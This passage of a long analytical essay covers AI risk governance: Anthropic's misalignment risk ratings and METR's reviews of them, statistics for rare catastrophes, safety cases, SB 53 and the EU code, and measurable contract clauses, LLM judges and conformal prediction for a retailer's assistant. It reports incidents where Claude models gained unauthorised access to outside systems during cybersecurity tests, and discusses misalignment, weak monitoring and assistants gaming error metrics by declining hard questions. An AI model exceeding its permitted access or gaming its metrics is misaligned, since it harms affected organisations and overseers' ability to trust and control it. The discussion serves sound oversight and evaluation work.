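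| Unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Similar evidence |
| Misalignment that someone causes on purpose | Low risk | The difficulty of doing it undetected and the lack of a motive |

For each of the three kinds of misalignment in the middle rows, Anthropic breaks the risk into the probability $p$ that it exists, the expected harm $h$ if it does, and the fraction $u$ of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is

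$$R=p_1h_1u_1+p_2h_2u_2+p_3h_3u_3 .$$

This is correct by definition, but nobody has reliable values to put into it. The factors may also depend on each other. Anthropic acknowledges that if its claim about covert abilities is wrong, many of the other claims fail too.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three protections to fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an assumption behind all three is wrong, in which case each fails 80% of the time. The chance becomes

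$$0.95\times 0.1^3+0.05\times 0.8^3\approx 2.7\%,$$

or about 27 times as high, mostly because of an assumption that is probably true.

Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" and that it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberate misalignment alone as "low", and that the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium", but he knows of no strict definition that separates the three ratings, and without one a reader cannot prove any of them wrong.

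### Why METR agreed but was not reassured

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report and describes the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

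METR's reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

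METR's position is consistent, since an engineer can think a bridge will probably hold and still refuse to certify it from incomplete drawings. METR gave a best guess, which is much weaker than the reasonable assurance an auditor might give. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the February report's claim about automated research. It agreed the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

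An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of past technical problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before about Model 2's abilities, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

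The early-warning threshold for this in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automated research. The company plans to complete certain security and oversight measures by the time its models reach the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic was not close to completing all the measures, so if the models had crossed the threshold, the company was late.

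Outsiders cannot settle this question. METR had much more access for its November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, perhaps more so for a safety company than for a commercial one, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

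Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they should not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk assessors and kept no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). This answers the complaint about access but not the one about independence. METR's criticisms are good evidence that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, but it cannot make the company act on them.

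### Why counting incidents is not enough

If a company cites its record so far to support a claim of low risk, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the company has searched for incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

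Even a perfect search could not show that catastrophes are rare enough. By the rule of three, finding none in 481 million transcripts is compatible with a rate of about 1 in 160 million, or about six catastrophes in the next billion transcripts. Similarly, after $T$ years without a catastrophe, the upper confidence bound is about $3/T$ per year, so three years without one are compatible with a rate of one a year. To support a claim of less than one catastrophe in 1,000 years, a company would need about 3,000 years without one.

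These calculations also assume that the future resembles the past. Developers replace their models every few months and give the new ones more access and harder tasks. Even if a model could not have carried out a harmful plan in July, its successor may be able to, and the July record contains no information about how that successor would behave.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center are looking for a way to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if no test had ever produced such a failure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) explains that they hope to detect structure in the model as it forms during training and calculate the failure rate from it. This would address the problem directly, but Winer says the method still lacks several ingredients.

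### Structured safety arguments

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation face the same problem and often use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. Anthropic's report has much of this structure. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI, Clymer and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, and that it is trustworthy enough not to try. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly on the ground that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe.

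A safety case lets reviewers find weak evidence, though it doesn't make that evidence stronger. Anthropic published its list of eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, so Mowshowitz could challenge it. He thinks ruling out eight known dangers is poor evidence about unexpected ones. In a good safety case, the company would also specify which results would make it withdraw its conclusion.

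Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. AI companies have a similar incentive to assume their models are safe, since they write their own safety cases and want to use the models.

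The argument also fails if a control it relies on is not running. Anthropic's February report listed filters against biological weapons among its protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were not running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August and, according to Mowshowitz, changed the February rating to "low". An outside examiner could catch this kind of error, because checking whether a filter is on doesn't require solving a hard scientific problem.

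### How OpenAI words its commitment

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with certain dangerous abilities. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition makes the size of the harm clearer than "catastrophic" does, but "sufficiently" is as open to interpretation as "low". OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

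In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because, Axios reported, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This is a more cautious way to use uncertain evidence than waiting for positive evidence of danger, because poor tests then lead to more protection rather than less. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, explains where each of its methods falls short but does not rate the remaining risk.

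### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law does not set a maximum level of risk, so it mostly turns a company's own process commitments into legal duties. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

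Anthropic keeps its legal commitments separate from its voluntary ones. The February report uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves SB 53, which defines the term by number of casualties and amount of damage, to separate compliance documents. Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic could therefore breach its voluntary policy without breaching the framework that the law enforces.

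SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If the attorney general challenged the "low" rating, Anthropic could cite METR's agreement as evidence that the rating was reasonable. The attorney general could reply that the public version made the company's monitoring look stronger than METR found it to be. The rating would be hard to prove false, but it would be much easier to disprove a statement that a filter covered all traffic when it did not. Congress could still weaken the law. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, would override significant parts of state legislation.

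The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of its signatories. Signing is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against such models since August 2026. Signatories must define in advance which risks they consider acceptable. They must also give the Commission a detailed justification for each of their most advanced models, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They commit to proceeding with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. In Europe, Anthropic has therefore kept a version of the promise it dropped from its own policy, although it is still the first to judge which risks are acceptable.

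## How to write a clause whose control can be measured

Anthropic rated the risk "low" without giving a number, and catastrophes are so rare that it may be impossible to estimate a useful number. But a customer-service assistant makes mistakes often enough that they can be counted, so a company buying one can ask for a commitment that could be tested on a few hundred answers.

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant that answers shoppers' questions from its help pages and links to the page it used. In the draft contract, the vendor promises that answers are "always grounded". A single unsupported sentence would break that promise. The retailer instead proposes a performance commitment that at most 2% of answers will contain a claim that the linked page does not support.

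### The parts of the clause

The percentage means little until both sides agree on what to count, who counts it and what happens after the count. The table lists the parts of the clause, with illustrative details, in the order a drafter can settle them.

| Part | Wording for the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Task and users | Answers in English to shoppers' questions about orders, deliveries, returns and warranties |
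| Error | An answer with at least one factual claim that the linked page does not support, or with a factual claim and no link |
| Sample | 600 answers that the retailer picks at random after the month ends, leaving out replies that decline to answer |
| Checker | Two outside reviewers who read the whole conversation and decide separately, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Limit | 2% of answers |
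| Confidence level | 95%, so six errors pass and seven fail |
| Frequency | Every month, with results within ten working days |
| Retest | Within two weeks of a new model, new instructions, new search software or a new subject on the help pages |
| Remedy | A 10% refund of the month's fee and a correction plan after a failed month; a right to end the contract after 19 errors in one month or three failed months in six |
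| Evidence | The sampled conversations, the help pages as they stood that day, each reviewer's decision and the model version, kept for two years |

Defining an error usually takes the most work. If a help page states that refunds "usually take five days" and the assistant promises a refund "within five days", reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the page supports the answer. An annex with 20 or 30 decided examples would settle most such disputes in advance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, similarly tells evaluators to define precisely and operationally what they measure and to acknowledge what the definition leaves out. A written definition with decided examples would also give an auditor the suitable criteria that "always grounded" lacks.

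The sample leaves out refusals because including them would lower the measured error rate. If half of the assistant's replies were refusals, including them would halve it.

The retailer samples its own shoppers' conversations because it cares about what they ask. The vendor might prefer a fixed list of 600 test questions, which is cheaper to reuse, but a score on that list measures accuracy only on those questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announced statistical guidance in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because another set of questions would have given a different score, and two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

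NIST has also published drafts on how to plan and run tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) invited comments from procurement specialists as well as engineers, and warns that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's objectives. Both are voluntary, and neither supplies a limit that a retailer could copy into a contract.

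A drafter can borrow notice and evidence requirements from GSA's final clause. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and document how they chose and supervised their subcontractors. An official can check both against dated records.

### What software can enforce

Some promises about the assistant need no percentage, because ordinary software around the model can enforce them.

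| Software can enforce | Only a sample can estimate |
|---|---|
| Every linked page exists on the retailer's website | Whether the page supports the answer |
| The assistant can open only the logged-in shopper's orders | Whether it describes those orders correctly |
| The assistant cannot pay a refund above $50 | Whether the refunds it does pay are right |
| The system deletes conversations after 90 days | Whether a model trained on them can still reproduce them |

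An absolute commitment is reasonable for everything in the left column. If the assistant opens a stranger's order, the software has a fault that an engineer can find and fix, whereas an unsupported answer may have no single cause. Public buyers already ask for such commitments. PubKGroup reports that GSA's June 2026 draft restricted access to government data and banned contractors from training models on it. A contractor can enforce that ban by storing the data where its training software has no permission to read it.

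These controls also need checking because they may be switched off, as Anthropic discovered with a filter for its contractors' conversations. The retailer could run a nightly test that tries to open another shopper's order, link to an invented page and pay a $51 refund. The log should show that all three attempts failed. A test account can do this in seconds, which is far less time than reviewing answers takes.

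### Why six errors pass and seven fail

If exactly 2% of the assistant's answers were wrong, a sample of 600 would contain 12 errors on average. It would contain six or fewer about 4.4% of the time and seven or fewer about 8.7% of the time. At a 95% confidence level, the retailer accepts at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose true error rate is at the limit, so the assistant passes only if the sample contains six or fewer errors.

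The same reasoning gives an upper confidence bound for any result. If reviewers find $k$ errors in $n$ answers, the bound is the rate $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05 .$$

The left side is the chance of finding $k$ errors or fewer. With no errors, it reduces to $(1-p)^n$, from which the rule of three is derived. For 600 answers, the bound is 1.96% with six errors and 2.18% with seven. The spreadsheet function BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) returns the bound.

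A vendor can often fail this test even when its assistant is well within the limit. An assistant with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would fail in about 39% of months. With a true rate of 0.5%, it would fail in about 3% of months, which means at least one failure in about one year out of three. A vendor that understands this will ask for a larger sample. With 2,400 answers, up to 36 errors pass, and an assistant with a true rate of 1% fails in only about 1% of months.

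The vendor could also ask the retailer to prove that the rate is above 2%. That would take at least 19 errors in a sample of 600, because an assistant with an error rate of exactly 2% would have less than a 5% chance of making 19 or more. With 7 to 18 errors, neither side can prove its case. Under the remedies in the table, the vendor therefore owes a small refund at 7 errors, because it has failed to show that it met the limit, and the retailer can leave at 19, because it can show that the vendor exceeded it.

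Review time rises quickly as limits tighten. The next table keeps the allowance at six errors and assumes that two reviewers each spend three minutes on an answer.

| Limit | Answers to review each month | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 60 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 120 |
| 0.5% | 2,400 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 1,200 |

The work in the last row would occupy more than seven people full time. That effort might be worthwhile for an assistant that advises on medicines, but hardly for one that explains how to return a kettle. A retailer could instead set a limit of 0.5% for questions about product safety and keep 2% for other questions, though it would need a separate sample for each group.

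### When software does the checking

A second AI model can check every answer for a few dollars, so vendors will want to use one instead of people. Suppose the checker flags 4% of the assistant's answers. Tests against human reviewers have shown that it catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. The share of answers that are really wrong is then

$$\frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{false-flag rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-flag rate}}=\frac{0.04-0.02}{0.80-0.02}\approx 2.6\%.$$

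Suppose 256 of 10,000 answers are wrong. The checker flags 205 of them and 195 of the 9,744 correct answers, for a total of 400 flags, or 4%. This raw figure overstates the error rate, but the corrected rate of 2.56% is still above the limit. If people reviewed only the flagged answers, as Pieces did, they would confirm 205 errors and report a rate of about 2.1%, which is too low because it leaves out the 51 errors the checker missed.

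Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form.

 

The catch rate and the false-flag rate are estimates, so the corrected figure is less certain than it looks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include this uncertainty. Suppose people had labelled 100 wrong answers and 500 good ones to test the retailer's checker. Even with 10,000 answers checked, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.9% to 4.2%. Nearly all of that width comes from the false-flag rate, because most answers are good and a small error in that rate changes the corrected figure a lot. With 5,000 labelled good answers, the interval would narrow to between 1.8% and 3.3%.

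An automatic checker therefore saves less human work than it seems to, at least for a limit as low as 2%. It is worth using when the retailer can use the labelled answers for many months or apply the checker to very many cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, after testing it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. In that test, the model identified 87% of the similar pairs and correctly rejected 97% of the others. The correction assumes that these rates hold for all 65,704 pairs.

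That assumption can fail when the model under test changes. The formula's denominator, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it at 0.38 when Mistral Large checked Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions, but only 0.09 when it checked Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using the same correction for two models made the less accurate one look better, with apparent confidence. A clause that relies on a checker should require the vendor to retest the checker whenever the assistant's model changes.

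The formula is also useless if the checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although people confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, an AI judge wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125, but the gate did not use those notes. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A contract should therefore specify what happens to each flag. Many of the faults also spanned several messages, such as an order that the assistant failed to place after the customer confirmed it, which is why the retailer's reviewers read whole conversations.

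### Conformal prediction and its conditions

A vendor may offer a mathematical guarantee that at least 90% of answers will contain no false claims. The usual method is conformal prediction, which *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) adapted to text by having software remove the least reliable claims from an answer. For the retailer's assistant, it would work like this:

1. The vendor collects the assistant's answers to 99 typical questions. Software splits each answer into single claims and gives every claim a confidence score.
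2. People mark each claim true or false. For each answer, the vendor finds the lowest cut-off score that would have removed every false claim.
3. The vendor sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th.
4. From then on, the software deletes any claim that scores at or below that cut-off before the shopper sees the answer.

A new answer also has a lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. There is thus at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the one the vendor chose, so that

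$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is true})\ge 0.90 .$$

This proof holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though the software must then delete more true claims to remove the false ones. The proof assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the new question could have swapped places with any of the 99 without changing the odds. If the vendor collects its questions in June and the retailer starts selling phone contracts in September, the guarantee no longer applies.

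Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when this condition fails. They set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to another model's answers. The share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the questions used to set the cut-off could bring the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

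An empty answer counts as factual in these calculations because it contains no false claims. A strict target can therefore make an assistant useless even though the guarantee holds. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) found that a fixed 90% target kept very little of the original text, and proposed varying the target by question.

When an assistant searches documents, the guarantees also depend on the search. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, warn that the guarantees do not hold generally, because exchangeability depends on how the search works. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the method to pick passages that support or contradict a claim. On a different collection of claims,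 the method fell short of its target by up to 12.7 percentage points, which would turn a promised 90% into about 77%. Their guarantee also assumes that the search has found a relevant passage, and it doesn't cover whether the claim is true.

Even when every condition holds, the 90% is an average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that results can be above the target for easy questions and below it for hard ones. Suppose 90% of shoppers ask about deliveries and get fully correct answers 95% of the time, while the other 10% ask about warranties and get them only 45% of the time. The average is still 90%. No method can guarantee 90% for each question without strong extra assumptions, but a vendor can set a separate cut-off for each topic. The retailer should treat conformal prediction as a control that may reduce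 errors, and continue its monthly sampling to find out whether it does.

### Six more clauses

The same approach works for other clauses in the catalogue. Each percentage in the table is a maximum for the 95% upper confidence bound, except the catch rate for human review, which is a minimum for the lower bound. The political clause is for a public agency with a similar assistant and replaces the duty in GSA's June draft that Pullin and colleagues describe.

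| Old wording | New wording | What the new clause leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | In at most 2% of 1,000 pairs of refund requests that differ only in the shopper's name, the assistant will offer different outcomes. | Differences linked to dialect or anything else besides names |
| The contractor must "ensure" that the system does not favour ideological positions | The vendor will publish the assistant's standing instructions. For at most 10% of the 500 paired questions in Annex B, a panel with members from both parties will rate one answer as less helpful than the other. | Topics outside the annex, and whether the answers are true |
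| "Human review prior to finalization of AI-assisted decisions" | Staff will record their own decision on every refund above $50 before they see the assistant's. They will catch at least 80% of the 100 wrong recommendations that the retailer plants each month. | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Deletion of "all copies, backups and derivatives" | The vendor will delete the listed files from live storage within 30 days and from backups within 90, and will leave them out of all later training. | What an already trained model can reproduce |
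| "Protect against adversarial manipulation" | The assistant will have no access to other shoppers' orders. Outside testers will succeed in at most 5% of 200 scenarios, with up to 100 attempts at each. | Attacks that nobody has invented yet, except where the access limit blocks them |
| Safeguards to prevent infringing output | A filter will block every answer that shares 50 consecutive words with a text in the index. The vendor will pay any copyright judgment over an answer that passed the filter. | Whether a court will find infringement |

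The bias test needs a comparison, because the assistant may treat even identical requests differently. The testers should also send 1,000 pairs of requests with the same name. If outcomes differ in ten of those pairs and in 11 of the pairs with different names, the names probably made little difference. If outcomes differ in only one same-name pair but in 11 different-name pairs, the retailer has a problem even though the assistant passed, since the clause allows up to 12.

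The copyright clause combines a rule that software can enforce with a promise to pay, like the one Microsoft made.

### Insurance that pays when a model misses its target

In 2026 Mosaic Insurance and the reinsurer Munich Re began offering AI vendors up to €15 million of cover for missing an agreed accuracy target. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of targets, such as a valuation model that comes within 10% of a property's sale price, or a fraud detector that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The policy states the threshold, and the insurer compares the model's predictions with what happened. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reports that this lets the insurer pay quickly, without a long investigation.

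In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re states that "No model can ever be perfect", but also offers to insure a vendor's guarantee that its software will catch all fraudulent transactions. If the software misses one, the insurer pays the customer's loss. Suppose a bank faces 10,000 fraud attempts a year, the software misses 2% of them, and each miss costs $200. The insurer should expect to pay $40,000 a year and can charge a little more than that. The guarantee works as a promise to pay even though the software doesn't catch all fraud. A vendor that advertised "catches all fraud" without explaining that it only promises payment for misses could still mislead its customers.

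Other companies offer variations. According to GARP, one chatbot warranty pays if the chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters" and causes a financial loss, whereas a typical professional liability policy would require the customer to sue first. Armilla insures companies against AI liability for up to $25 million in total and $5 million per model. Fortune (2025) describes the startup AIUC's plan to combine a standard for AI agents with audits and liability cover, much as car insurers once developed crash tests.

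Cover of this kind suits predictions about fraud and property prices because the right answer eventually becomes known, when a customer reports a stolen payment or a house sells. The retailer has no similar way to learn that an answer about warranties was unsupported, so an insurer would need the results of the monthly reviews. After a year the retailer would have 7,200 reviewed answers, a reasonable basis for pricing the cover.

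Insurance also gives the vendor less reason to reduce errors, since someone else pays for them. Munich Re partly deals with this by basing the premium on the model's quality and stability. The payout also covers only the insured loss. If a shopper misses a return deadline because of a wrong answer, a payment to the retailer doesn't help the shopper unless the contract requires the retailer to pass it on.

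### When a target gets in the way

A common objection to numerical targets is that people meet the number and neglect its purpose. This objection applies to the grounding clause. Suppose the assistant gets 9,000 easy questions a month and answers 1% of them wrongly, and gets 1,000 hard ones and answers 15% of them wrongly. Its overall error rate is 2.4%. If the vendor makes it decline every hard question, the rate falls to 1%, but 1,000 shoppers get no help. The assistant could also copy whole help pages into its answers, which would make them perfectly grounded but tedious to read.

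The retailer can block the most obvious tricks with a second limit, such as requiring the assistant to answer at least 90% of the sampled questions that the help pages cover. It could also ask shoppers whether their problem was solved. Drawing the sample after the month has ended helps too, because the vendor can't train the assistant on the sampled questions in advance. NIST is trying a similar approach in its AITE programme, which tests models on data that developers have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

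The more serious objection is that measurement draws attention to whatever is easiest to measure. The International Network warns that automatic grading creates pressure to test things a machine can easily score, and recommends checking those scores against human judgement on a representative sample. Software can compare an answer with a help page much more easily than it can tell whether a grieving customer got a considerate reply. An accuracy score can also hide inconsistency, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on how reliable AI agents are. If the assistant gives the right return deadline four times out of five, the retailer may want that inconsistency reported separately from overall accuracy.

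As the objection says, no set of limits covers everything the retailer wants. That is a good reason to keep reading complaints and to change measures that stop being useful, but not to go back to "always grounded", which gives the vendor even more freedom to neglect shoppers. The retailer should also stop the vendor from claiming more than a good result supports. Salaudeen and colleagues describe how developers cite a test of 448 science questions as evidence of general scientific reasoning, although it mainly supports claims about multiple-choice questions in three subjects. Similarly, passing the grounding test would not justify advertising "98% accurate", because the help pages may be wrong.

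### Does an error rate look like an admission?

Vendors' lawyers may worry that a published error rate will help people sue. If the assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, a 2% limit allows 2,000 unsupported ones, and a plaintiff's lawyer could cite that figure in court. The vendor may also lose customers to a competitor that still advertises "hallucination-free" answers.

But a vendor that publishes no error rate usually disclaims responsibility for errors, which is a much broader admission than a rate would be. Stanford Law School argues that developers who use these disclaimers are telling users they have "zero confidence in the app". When liability depends on whether a company took reasonable care, records of monthly tests are useful evidence. Air Canada had no such records to show the tribunal. In the Georgia case, OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not prove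 that it was at fault.

The worry is more justified when the records show a specific problem. If reviewers report in March that the assistant keeps inventing a 60-day return period, and it is still doing so in June, those records will hurt the vendor badly. Without testing, the assistant would still have made the error, and shoppers' complaints might have created a similar record. It is safer to fix the error in March and keep evidence of the fix.

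The competitor's advantage is harder to remove, because one vendor cannot make the others honest. A buyer can do more by giving every bidder the same definition of an error and the same 600 questions, then asking each to put its result in the contract. A vendor that advertises "hallucination-free" answers would have to commit to its measured error rate or explain why it won't.
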